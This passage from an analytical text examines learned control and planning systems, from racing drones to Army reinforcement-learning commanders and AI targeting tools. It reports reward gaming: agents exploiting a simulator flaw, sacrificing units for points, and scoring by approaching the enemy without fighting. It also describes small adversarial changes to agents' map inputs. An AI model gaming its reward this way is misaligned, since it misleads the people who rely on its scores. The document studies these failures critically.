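Vision-language-action models also learn mostly by copying. The software cuts the camera image into patches and the written instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each patch and token into a list of numbers. A large network processes all the lists together and predicts the next token, as a language model does, but some of its tokens stand for movements. A common scheme divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If the turn rate can lie between −64 and +64 degrees per second, each step covers half a degree per second, and token 148 means a turn of about 10 degrees per second to the right. Ordinary code converts the token back into a turn rate and sends it to the flight controls.

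The training loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token in the recording. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. In this plain form the loss depends only on p, so it is the same whether the network puts the remaining probability on a turn that is half a degree per second off or on a turn in the opposite direction.

RaceVLA, a model from 2025, applies the idea to drone racing. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, it was trained on expert pilots' flights, labelled with descriptions such as "aggressive apex cutting" or "conservative trajectory", and it produces racing lines in visibly different styles. This is good evidence that words can change how such a model flies. But "conservative" means whatever looked conservative to the people who labelled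 the flights, and it doesn't guarantee any particular distance from an obstacle. Being able to read the instruction also doesn't show a person how the model turns it into movement. The same caution applies to Scout AI's Fury.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of all future rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two racing drones from the Micro Air Vehicle Lab (MAVLab) at Delft University of Technology differ in how much of the task one network handles. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that keeps separate steps for vision and position and uses reinforcement learning only for control. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of those steps with one network. All five people who wrote *SkyDreamer*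 also worked on *MonoRace*.

SkyDreamer makes 90 decisions a second with a discount factor γ of 0.997. A reward one second away therefore counts for 76 per cent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for 7 per cent. That suits a track with laps of three or four seconds. With the same settings, a consequence a minute away would have almost no influence on training.

Trial and error needs a simulator, because the policy crashes constantly at first. In the Live Science article *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, Guido de Croon of the Delft team spoke of "millions of tries". He added that MonoRace's controller trained in a simplified physics simulator without simulated vision, because its input is a position estimate rather than an image.

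Training on images takes far more computation. The simulator has to render an image for every decision, and the network has to learn from the reward alone which of several thousand pixels matter. SkyDreamer trained for 17 million steps, or about 52 hours of flight at 90 steps a second. This took roughly 50 hours on part of one high-end graphics processor, so the simulated flight ran at about real-time speed. Helsing's Gripen agent, by contrast, gathered experience thousands of times faster than real time.

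Researchers have several ways to reduce the amount of training needed. One is to train with information that the drone will not have in flight. Many methods train the policy network, called the actor, together with a second network, called the critic, which estimates the return. The training program uses this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. In a simulator, the critic can receive the drone's exact position while the actor receives only images. Engineers discard the critic after training. A reviewer should check that nothing in the finished system still depends on information that was available only in training.

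Developers can also vary the simulator, because a policy trained on one exact copy of a drone may fail on the real one. The MonoRace team randomly changed thrust, drag, motor response and other properties before each simulated flight. In all but the fastest of the controllers they list, the range was 30 to 55 per cent either side of the measured value. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a policy that transferred to a drone with characteristics significantly different from those in training. But wide ranges can reduce speed. The MonoRace team found a clear trade-off between speed and robustness, and their fastest controller had narrower ranges for several properties.

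World models reduce the need for a simulator. A world model is a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. It learns to use the current list and the action to predict the next list, the reward and whether the flight will end. The policy can then practise inside these predictions. Verraest and colleagues cite a robot that learned to walk this way from one hour of real movement, with no simulator. But when the world model predicts wrongly, the policy practises for events that won't happen.

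### MonoRace

MonoRace carries one camera, which takes 90 images a second. A network called GateNet marks the pixels that belong to a racing gate, producing a mask, which is a black-and-white picture of the gates alone. Ordinary code finds the edges in the mask, extends them until they cross, and matches the resulting corners with a map of the track. (The paper describes this map, although Live Science reports that the drone had no preloaded map.) The code then calculates the camera's position from the corners and the known size of the gates. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges this position with readings from the accelerometers and gyroscopes.

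The last stage, the controller, receives 24 numbers, including the drone's position and speed relative to the next gate, and returns four motor commands 500 times a second. It has three layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 weights. ALVINN had over 36,000 weights in 1989 because its input was an image. GateNet and the position code run on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the same family of modules that reporters photographed in the Russian drones.

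The controller's reward is a sum of terms. The main one is progress,

λ · min(dₖ₋₁ − dₖ, v_max · Δt)

where dₖ is the distance to the next gate at step k, λ is the weight of the term and Δt is the length of a step. The cap v_max means that flying faster earns nothing extra, which the team used to train slower and safer controllers. There is a bonus for passing a gate. Penalties apply to fast rotation, to passing a gate off-centre, to abrupt motor commands, to crashes, and to pointing the camera more than 60 degrees away from the next gate. The team adjusted the weights of these terms between one controller and the next during the competition.

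That competition took place in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, in a hall without an external positioning system. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates, each with a 1.5-metre opening. MonoRace won the time trial against the other autonomous teams, then beat three human pilots in a knockout tournament. MAVLab describes the pilots as former world champions of the Drone Champions League. MonoRace's fastest run, 16.56 seconds by the team's own timing, came in the semi-final. Its top speed on the track was 28 metres per second.

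In the published results for the knockout heats, MonoRace took 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final by the organisers' timing. The best time by anyone else in the published heats is 19.14 seconds. The results show an x instead of a time for each of the three champions in the heat against MonoRace, and also for MonoRace in the final. An x presumably means that the drone did not complete its laps. MonoRace was clearly faster, but its opponents' failures to finish also helped it through the tournament.

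The drone also crashed into a gate after hard turns pushed its accelerometers beyond their limit of 16 g and threw off its position estimate. The team could find the cause because the flight records included the position estimate, and they replaced the bad readings with calculated ones. Electrical interference from a loose camera cable also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten flights. The drone completed the track with half its images corrupted, but with three quarters corrupted it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next.

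In simulation, the controllers succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, even when the drone's properties were varied by 30 per cent. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times matched real ones closely, but simulated crash rates matched less closely. The simulator always gave the controller a correct position, but some real crashes began with a wrong one. Anyone given a simulated success rate should therefore ask which errors the simulator could produce.

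### SkyDreamer

SkyDreamer removes the corner finding, the position calculation, the Kalman filter and the separate controller. Its policy takes a 64-by-64 mask, the rotation rates, the motor speeds and a list of where the next gates are, and returns four motor commands. GateNet, which Verraest and colleagues trained separately, still runs first to produce the mask from the same kind of camera image. Their phrase "directly from pixels to motor commands" refers to the pixels of that mask. In the formula u = s(π(p(o))), GateNet is part of p, so the system is end-to-end from the mask onwards, not from raw sensor data.

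A reviewer can look at the mask and see whether it shows a gate, so the system still has one intermediate result that a person can read. The mask also leaves out spectators, other drones and colours, so the policy cannot learn to respond to them.

The reward at each step is

r = 5 · progress − rotation penalty + 30 · gate bonus

Progress is the distance gained towards the next gate, in metres. The gate bonus is 1 at the centre of the gate and falls to 0 at the edge. A crash ends the flight, so the policy gets no further reward, but there is no separate penalty.

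SkyDreamer's reward also has no term for where the camera points, yet the trained drone turns its camera towards the gates. MonoRace's team had to add a penalty for looking away, because their controller received a perfect position in simulation wherever the camera pointed. In SkyDreamer's training, pointing the camera at the wall produced an empty mask and, soon afterwards, worse flying. Joint training therefore linked camera direction to flying performance, which engineers would otherwise have had to do by hand. This is the strongest argument for end-to-end learning in either paper.

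SkyDreamer trained its policy on short flights generated by a world model. Each flight lasted 16 steps, less than a fifth of a second, and a critic estimated the return from there on. The team also trained the world model to estimate the drone's position, speed and other properties, using the exact values available in the simulator. These estimates remain available in flight and can partly explain what the network is doing. When the estimated position is past a gate, ordinary code also moves the list on to the next one.

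Clean simulated masks differ a good deal from real ones, which have rounded corners and missing pieces. The researchers therefore trained another network, on about 4,000 real and simulated masks, to add realistic flaws to the clean ones. They also simulated camera and motor delays and varied the camera's mounting angle on the drone.

The real drone reached 13 metres per second and 6 g in an area of about 6 by 6 metres, and up to 21 metres per second on a larger track. These are the flight records that the two papers give:

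| Drone and track | Flights | Completed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoRace, most reliable controller | 43 | 38 | Mostly development or hardware faults |
| MonoRace, controller that won the time trial | 7 | 5 | Overloaded accelerometers |
| SkyDreamer, three small tracks | 15 | 15 | One more flight, aborted, is not in the count |
| SkyDreamer, large track | 6 | 5 | Camera angle outside the training range |

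SkyDreamer's record on the small tracks needs qualification. In the aborted flight, the estimated position never quite passed the gate, so the list did not advance to the next one, and the team changed the threshold afterwards. For one type of gate, the team had to cover part of the room because GateNet kept mistaking that part for a gate. Fifteen successes in a row are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 per cent.

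The drone that crashed on the large track had its camera at an angle that the training had not covered. All five successes came from another drone, whose camera angle was within the training range. On a small track, a weak battery cut the maximum motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, well below the lowest value in training, but the policy adjusted its path and finished all five laps. Conditions outside the training range are therefore a useful warning sign, though nobody can tell from the range alone whether the policy will cope with them.

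### Whether end-to-end flight has caught up

Bahnam and colleagues write that end-to-end vision policies have "not yet matched" the best systems with separate steps. They cite four earlier policies. According to Verraest and colleagues, three of these flew real drones on images that a computer rendered using data from an external tracking system. Only the fourth, published by Geles and others in 2024 with "from pixels" in its title, used the real camera. It reached 2 g, but it also ran a segmentation network before the policy, so the claim that racing drones have flown using pixels alone needs qualifying.

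SkyDreamer came much closer in speed and acceleration. Its paper rates it as "likely" to be at champion level but reports no race against a human or MonoRace, and the two drones' times come from different tracks. Bahnam and colleagues' verdict is hardly a defence of the old method, since they suggest end-to-end learning as a possible solution to MonoRace's weaknesses.

In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy could fly a drone through tracks it had not trained on. Policies trained on a single track completed none of the new ones. They had in effect memorised one path, and the drone crashed when the researchers added a gate along that same path. A policy trained on many changing tracks completed 60.8 per cent of the new ones from images, and 69.8 per cent when it received the exact positions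 of the gates. Dividing these rates by the paper's combined score for success and speed suggests that laps flown from images took more than twice as long as laps flown with exact gate positions.

This is progress, since the earlier method used for comparison reached 2.4 per cent even with exact positions. But the image policy also received the drone's speed and orientation, and its images showed the next gate at full brightness and later gates darker, none of which a camera supplies. For the real flights on four human-designed tracks, the team used the policy that received exact positions.

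The label "end-to-end" needs checking in other papers as well. The policies in *E2E-Fly* (2026) receive a mask or a depth map together with the drone's speed and attitude. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on 42 tracking cameras around the hall. The review that describes RaceVLA defines end-to-end control as going from raw sensor observations to flight commands, but gives as an early example a network that received the drone's measured state. *Crazyflow*'s policy did start from camera images and motion sensors, but it steered to goals in one familiar room, which is much easier than racing.

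A win over human pilots one year does not guarantee a win the next. At the January 2026 event in Abu Dhabi, TII Racing, a team from the emirate's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832, according to the organisers' press release, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026). The world champion MinChan Kim then beat TII Racing's drone in a best-of-nine contest, in which the drone hit a gate in the deciding race (DroneLife, 2026). *On Your Own* (2025) had described a TII Racing system that could match professional pilots. Bahnam and colleagues count that system among the best with separate steps, but it may not be the one that flew in January.

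### What the reward leaves out

Both Delft teams' early policies switched the motors between minimum and full power, since that was the fastest way round the track in simulation. On real drones this made the motors overheat, and Verraest and colleagues mention motors burning out. The simulator did not model motor temperature and the reward had no term for it, so training did not penalize overheating. Because the fault was easy to notice, each team was able to correct it by adding a reward term for smoother commands.

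More generally, suppose that a feature z affects neither the reward nor what happens next in the simulator. Then for every policy that uses z, there is another that ignores z and collects at least as much reward, so training does not push the network to represent z. The network may still carry some information about z by accident, or because the engineers started from a network trained for another purpose, but nobody can count on that. Training can push the network to represent features that affect the reward indirectly, as it did with SkyDreamer's camera.

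MonoRace's reward had no term for other aircraft, and none appeared in its simulator or masks. In a race with four autonomous drones, it caught up with the slower ones and flew into one of them. The controller was flying as it had in the time trial. Bahnam and colleagues knew about this limitation, but a buyer who had watched only the time trial would have seen no sign of it.

Adding the missing term can cause a new problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to race through gates and avoid obstacles. A gate is also an obstacle, so a reward for keeping clear of obstacles would send the drone around the gates. They needed seven reward terms and three stages of training to balance the two aims. The drone then completed every trial at up to 8 metres per second in real flight, although its policy received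 the drone's position relative to the gates as well as the depth image.

The weights in a reward also set the trade-offs between goals. In SkyDreamer's reward, passing a gate through the exact centre is worth as much as six metres of progress. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the vehicle on the road, a network proposes plans and is rewarded for getting the convoy across the bridge on time. If the reward has no term for civilians, it doesn't train the network to distinguish a truck from a bus full of passengers when both delay the convoy equally. If the reward includes a finite penalty for endangering civilians, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. A legal prohibition doesn't allow this trade-off, which is a good reason to enforce it with a separate check on the network's output. But that check must be able to identify the vehicle as a bus, and the network may not supply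 this information if its training didn't reward it for representing the difference.

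## Plans and target recommendations as learned outputs

Networks that output plans or ranked targets learn by the same methods as networks that steer, but they lack most of the conditions that made racing drones trainable, including fast feedback. A racing drone is rewarded for each metre of progress, so a good turn raises its reward within a second, while a commander who holds back a company may not learn for days whether that was right.

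The delay alone is a serious obstacle. Battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game that many researchers use as a stand-in for war, can last tens of thousands of steps. With SkyDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a victory 10,000 steps away would count for less than a trillionth of its value. Engineers can move the factor closer to 1, but then the return that follows each order also includes the effects of thousands of other orders, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered.

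A system that learns to plan also has few examples to copy. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) recounts that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, learned partly from hundreds of thousands of expert games. No army has records of that many battles. Another difficulty is that the number of possible combinations of orders grows exponentially with the number of units. If five groups of units can each receive any of ten orders, there are 100,000 combinations at every step.

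The most serious problem is that there is no agreed way to score a military decision. A race can be scored by lap time, but two competent officers can disagree about whether taking a hill was worth losing a platoon. Someone has to turn that judgement into a number before training starts, and even technical settings can then influence tactics. Goecks and colleagues cite experiments by Boron and Darken in which the discount factor affected which principles of war the agents' behaviour followed, such as massing forces.

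### Artificial commanders in two simulators

The US Army Research Laboratory has published unusually detailed accounts of networks it trained to command. Besides Goecks and colleagues, the main source is *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021). The laboratory trained the networks on a hypothetical battle called TigerClaw, which Army experts wrote for a captains' course. The friendly force, Blue, must cross a dry riverbed, or wadi, at one of a few crossing points and defeat the enemy force, Red.

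The laboratory built the battle in two simulators, the video game StarCraft II and the military planning tool OpSim. In StarCraft II, the researchers redrew the map and gave the game's science-fiction units military symbols, ranges and speeds, so that a "marine" became infantry and a "banshee" became aviation.

| | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observed | 20 map layers of 64 by 64 points and 13 other numbers | 17 quantities, such as damage, location, fuel, ammunition and perceived enemy units |
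| What it could order | Select units, move, attack a position, patrol, do nothing | Move, change speed, halt, fire, call for fire and a few others |
| Reward | +10 for each Blue platoon that crosses, −10 for retreating; +10 for each Red platoon destroyed, −10 for each Blue one | +1 for an enemy unit destroyed, +0.5 for one damaged; −1 and −0.5 for Blue's own; −0.01 per kilometre from the goal at every step |
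| Baseline | Random orders; a human player in 10 battles | A program following rules that military experts wrote from doctrine |
| Result in 100 test battles | Slightly higher reward than the human, fewer Blue losses | Average Blue losses of 0.4 instead of about 4; Red losses of 8.4 instead of 5.4 |

Goecks and colleagues compared their StarCraft agent with ten battles by one human player and described its performance in their results section as "comparable" and slightly better. Their conclusion that such agents can "outperform significantly" both human and doctrine-based baselines is therefore too strong for the human baseline.

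The OpSim result is better evidence. Blue's losses fell by about nine tenths, and Narayanan and colleagues describe an earlier training run that reduced them to 0.5. The agent fought only with its tank and mechanised infantry companies and kept weaker units away from the enemy, which an officer would recognise as sensible. But the agent was compared with a set of rules, not an officer, and it trained and fought in the same scenario. Goecks and colleagues say it is "still an open research question" how much variety an agent needs in training to cope with a different battle.

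In early experiments, an agent found a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. That would remove much of the difficulty from a battle over crossing a riverbed. Goecks and colleagues warn that researchers often find such exploits only when they inspect the trained agent's behaviour, since the reward can rise in the same way whether the agent is fighting well or exploiting a flaw.

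### A plan that wins on points

Under the StarCraft reward, a Blue platoon that crosses the wadi, destroys one Red platoon and is then lost earns 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points, while a platoon that waits on the near side earns nothing. The reward therefore favours losing a platoon in such an attack over holding it in reserve, and Goecks and colleagues report that their trained policies sacrificed units for a higher final score.

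Suppose each side has 12 platoons and a village lies beside the best crossing point. The figures are invented, but the scoring method is the laboratory's. In plan A, all 12 platoons attack through the village. In plan B, nine go around it and three stay in reserve.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue platoons across | 12 (+120) | 9 (+90) |
| Red platoons destroyed | 10 (+100) | 8 (+80) |
| Blue platoons lost | 4 (−40) | 2 (−20) |
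| **Score** | **180** | **150** |
| Civilians killed (not scored) | 40 | 0 |
| Platoons in reserve (not scored) | 0 | 3 |

Training would push a network towards plan A. A commander would reject it because it kills 40 civilians for two more Red platoons and leaves no reserve to meet a counterattack. A reserve is particularly hard to score because its value may become apparent only the next day, after the simulated battle has ended.

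Suppose the engineers add a penalty of w points for each civilian death. Plan B then scores higher only if w is greater than 30/40, or 0.75. At w = 1, plan A scores 140 and loses by 10 points. But if plan A destroyed all 12 Red platoons instead of 10, it would score 160 and beat plan B, because destroying one Red platoon offsets ten civilian deaths. Few commanders would endorse any such exchange rate, but the reward function has to contain one. The simulator would also have to include civilians, and the published list of TigerClaw units contains only combat forces.

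### AGAMOTTO

A recent Army project produced high scores without military success. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, meant to help small-unit leaders plan within a few hours. The leader marks friendly and enemy positions on a tablet map, and a simulator recreates the situation. An agent then uses reinforcement learning to search for a good course of action, running on a gaming computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. In the first tests, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California.

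The agent received only two sets of coordinates, its own and the objective's. Corbett trained five versions with different settings, and all of them finished within his six-hour limit. Three averaged rewards between 7.75 and 8.66 and killed no enemy soldiers at all. One version did average one enemy kill per run, at the cost of half a friendly loss, but its average reward was only 2.04. (That version used a reduced set of rewards, so its total isn't directly comparable.)

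The published reward values help to explain this. The agent gained 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, which can add up to 10 points over a run of 5,000 steps. Killing ten enemy soldiers without loss earned 9.5 points: 0.45 for each soldier and 5 for destroying the squad. A squad that moved closer and then won would collect both rewards. But three of the versions earned most of their high averages just by moving closer, since the list contains no other positive reward for an agent that kills nobody.

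Discounting reduced the value of fighting even further. With Corbett's discount factor of 0.99, the 5-point bonus for destroying the enemy squad is worth less than a single step forward if the bonus is more than about 780 decisions away. Corbett suspects that the agents settled too early on behaviour that was only locally good, which fits these figures.

He concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably insufficient for this purpose. He proposes starting from the leader's own plan and letting the agent improve it, but he has not yet tested this.

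Another way to shorten the delay is to reward intermediate goals. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, a 2026 paper, divides the work between a strategist and an executor. The strategist issues commands in four categories, including military posture and the mix of units, with 192 possible combinations. Each command has a deadline and a test that ends in success, failure or timeout, so the executor gets feedback long before the game ends, and a person can read what it was supposed to be doing. If a new command interrupts an old one, the software leaves the old one out of the success rate.

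### Small changes to the input

An agent that commands well in a simulator still depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained similar agents on TigerClaw and on a second battle in which Blue had to defend Fort Irwin. The agents received a map image of 256 by 256 points and 287 other numbers. To keep the number of possible orders manageable, the researchers divided the Blue units into five groups. Each group could either do nothing or attack towards one of nine areas of the map, so the agents' orders were much coarser than a real operations order.

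The researchers then altered the agents' input slightly, aiming for changes that a person looking at the map would hardly notice. In most cases the agents' median reward dropped steeply. In TigerClaw, Blue's aviation, which was crucial to winning, finished with 2 per cent of its health, while Red's kept 77 per cent. In the defensive battle, Blue lost only slightly more units than before, but it wandered away from the enemy and let far more of Red survive.

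One TigerClaw agent was barely affected by the tampering, but it had also performed worse than the others without it. Another agent was similarly resistant when the researchers stopped its training early. Both tended to issue the same orders even when their input changed slightly. Resistance to tampering can therefore be a sign that an agent's orders depend little on the situation.

The attack makes the strong assumption that an opponent has the network's weights and can intercept its input. But it shows the limits of the usual safeguard, in which an officer looks at the same map as the agent, because the officer would have seen nothing wrong with the map.

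### Why the agents start from a list of units

Narayanan and colleagues call their method "end-to-end". It runs from the simulator's state to an order with no readable step in between, but it does not start from raw sensor data. OpSim supplies numbers about units that it has already identified. StarCraft II supplies images, but the game draws them from its own record of where every unit is. Even with "fog of war" switched on, which hides distant enemies, a visible tank is always recognizable, with no blur or tree cover to obscure it.

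Corbett objects to training on such images because a real operation has no simulation screen to read. His solution, two sets of coordinates, is even further from raw sensor data. For any of these agents to work in the field, something else would first have to detect, track and identify the units. In the formula u = s(π(p(o))), nearly the whole modular pipeline would be part of p.

Speed is one reason for this design. The OpSim agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, using 39 parallel workers. A TigerClaw battle lasts about eight hours in real time. If rendering realistic sensor images slowed each battle to real time, as it roughly did with SkyDreamer's flights, the same 39 workers would need about five years, assuming every battle ran its full length. SkyDreamer's simulator had to produce images for only one small camera, whereas a brigade has many drones and radars.

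The other problem, which more computing power would not solve, is that a single pixel has very little influence on who wins. Suppose that spotting one missile launcher raises Blue's chance of victory from 50 to 51 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, an analyst would need nearly 40,000 battles in which Blue spotted the launcher, and as many in which it did not, to detect the difference reliably. A network that learned only from victory and defeat would face the same noise, and would also have to discover that the launcher mattered. By contrast, a detector trained on labelled pictures gets a correction from every picture.

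Engineers could combine the two kinds of training, as UniAD does for driving. That design brings back the readable steps, which would help a reviewer.

### Language models as planners

Language models avoid the shortage of recorded battles by learning from text. The Army Research Laboratory uses this approach in COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"). According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), commanders enter the mission as text or an image and receive plans within seconds. The system includes military doctrine with the request instead of retraining the model. In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin. The Army's account, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (DVIDS), gives no figures for the quality of the system's plans.

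A language model trained on many plans can write something that looks like one, but its training did not measure whether those plans worked. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that tests the language model's plans by running them in a simulation. It reports 19.4 per cent more mission success and 41.7 per cent lower cost than a language model that plans in a single step. Success here is defined by the simulator, so anything the simulator omits is also missing from these figures.

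The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all ten would have worked, and a general on the project said the errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The U.S. Department of War nevertheless rated the software's accuracy as on par with the human teams', and reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent.

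In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that the best tool's plans in the third experiment were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent for the human planners. This compares the best of several tools with ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents and spreadsheets, but the company behind the best tool had reworked all of it so that its software could process it. The organisers also had to add weather effects by hand.

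The experiment is good evidence that software can combine prepared information quickly and without omitting any of it, but it involved no raw sensor data. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force held a larger follow-up in May 2026 but was still analysing the data in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

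### From imagery to a target ranking

In principle, a single network could take in a satellite image and return a ranked list of targets. There seems to be no public description of a system that does this. The published designs that come closest keep the steps apart:

- *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) outlines an assistant for wide-area aerial video. One part finds moving objects, and a separate threat analysis rates them and shows the officer the main reason, for example an object's speed and direction.
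- *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) judges whether an aircraft is a threat from its probable type and four features of the encounter's geometry, so the sensing comes first.
- *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) does start from radar images. It tests whether a model can classify targets, describe images and answer questions about them, which stops short of ranking.

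A network could not rank targets from imagery alone. A radar site's importance depends on where the commander intends to fly tomorrow, which no picture of the site shows. The network would also need the commander's plan as an input and, for training, many rankings that experts agreed were good.

Maven Smart System is the closest system in use to an end-to-end one, although its detectors and language model are separate parts. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that during the war with Iran the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes target lists that commanders can generate by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank by "strategic importance". It is unclear how the software calculates that importance and who chose the criteria.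 The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), so there is no official figure for how often the system wrongly placed a target near the top of the list.

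## Which intermediate results disappear, and what each was for

In the example of the vehicle on the road, every step of the chain produced a result a person could read: a box, a track, a label, a merged picture, a threat assessment and a plan. If a single end-to-end network replaced the chain, the drone's video would go in and only the plan would come out, such as holding the convoy for twenty minutes. The commander could still reject the plan, but the staff would no longer have the results they used to check it. Some of that information would still be in the network's activations, where nobody can read it. Other parts would be gone, and a few were never in the video.

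### What a network has to keep

A network doesn't need to tell two situations apart if they call for the same output, so it may need to keep little information. Placing a vehicle in the right 10-metre square, in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, means choosing one square out of a million, which takes about 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers. Choosing one of four plans takes two bits. The early layers need far more than two bits, because the right plan may depend on details anywhere in the image, but training doesn't require the network to keep the vehicle's position through to the last layer.

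A network that plans better doesn't always produce better readable intermediate results. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) tested a training method for driving networks and found that the full method gave the smallest planning errors and the fewest collisions. Two cut-down versions planned worse but did better on several side tasks, such as mapping the road and predicting where other road users would go.

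### The results and the people who used them

The table covers a network trained only on its final output. The last column is inferred from how training works, not measured on a military system.

| Result | Who used it | The check that depended on it | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and score | Sensor operator | Is there a vehicle in the box? | Probably kept in unreadable form |
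| Track history | Track operators, analysts | Is this the vehicle from ten minutes ago, and where did it come from? | Kept only as far as it affects the output |
| Uncertainty | Anyone pointing a sensor or weapon | Is the position accurate enough to act on? | Often lost, or merged into doubt about the action |
| Identity and evidence for it | Image analyst, commander | Is it military, and how can anyone tell? | The distinction may survive; the grounds are hard to separate out |
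| "Unknown" | Watch officer | Should someone look again first? | Lost unless the system has an output for it |
| Protected sites and people nearby | Planners, legal adviser | Is the target on or near something the force may not attack? | Site lists never enter; people count only if training made them count |
| Estimated civilian harm | Commander, legal adviser | Is the expected harm acceptable? | Not calculated, or merged into a total score |
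| Alternatives considered | Commander | Was there a less harmful option? | Depends on the design; often never calculated |
| Source of each fact | Intelligence staff | Do two reports really come from two sources? | Merged with everything else |

How much history a network keeps depends on its design. DAVE-2 processed one image at a time, so it kept none. A network with memory can retain information from earlier inputs, but training reinforces only the retention that improves the output. An analyst with a stored track can look back and find that the vehicle set out from a hospital. If the starting point made no difference to the decisions the network was trained on, the network may have no record of it.

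The loss function can also remove uncertainty. The output that minimises the average squared error is the mean of the recorded answers. If half the drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left with a steering command of −10, and half passed it on the right with +10, the best output by this measure is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Networks that give a probability to each possible action avoid this. Their probabilities show how uncertain the choice of action is, but a commander can't tell from them whether that uncertainty comes from doubt about the vehicle's position, its identity or the state of the bridge.

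An end-to-end system can also easily lose the answer "unknown". A network that must divide 100 per cent among "truck", "bus" and "tank" cannot report that a vehicle is none of the three. A 50 per cent score for "truck" may mean that the vehicle looks half like a truck and half like a bus, or that it resembles nothing in the training data. In a modular pipeline, "unknown" is one of the labels, and it usually leads someone to take a second look. Developers can give an end-to-end system the output "keep watching" if the training data contain enough cases in which waiting was right. The staff would then see that the system recommends waiting, but not what would change that recommendation.

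Armed forces keep lists of hospitals, places of worship and other sites that they may not attack. An image does not show whether a building is on such a list. A separate program can check a target against the list if the system supplies the target's coordinates, as one that outputs a ranked list of targets can. When a system outputs steering commands instead, removing the track also disables this check, because the program has no target position to look up.

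A commander can question an estimate of civilian harm by asking how many people would be harmed, at what time of day and with which weapon. If the harm enters a reward as a penalty, training may well lead the network to anticipate it, but only as part of a total score. A plan that scores 80 could gain 80 points and harm nobody, or gain 120 and lose 40 for civilian deaths, and nobody can recover the two parts from the total.

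Alternatives are the only intermediate result here that some end-to-end designs inherently keep. DeepMind's Atari network, for example, rated every possible action, and a reviewer could ask for a record of such ratings. DAVE-2 produced a single steering command, so it had no rejected options to record.

Knowing the source of a fact matters most when the fact turns out to be wrong. Suppose two reports describe a vehicle as hostile, and each report is four times as likely if the vehicle is hostile as if it is not. Starting from an even chance, one report raises the probability that it is hostile to 80 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to 94 per cent. If both came from the same informant, the right figure is 80. Staff who know the sources can correct the mistake of counting the informant twice, and if the informant proves unreliable, they can delete the reports and recalculate the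 probability. An end-to-end network that received both reports has combined them with all its other inputs. If the inputs were stored, the staff could run the network again without the reports, but they would get a new plan rather than a corrected probability.

### What a hand-off can discard

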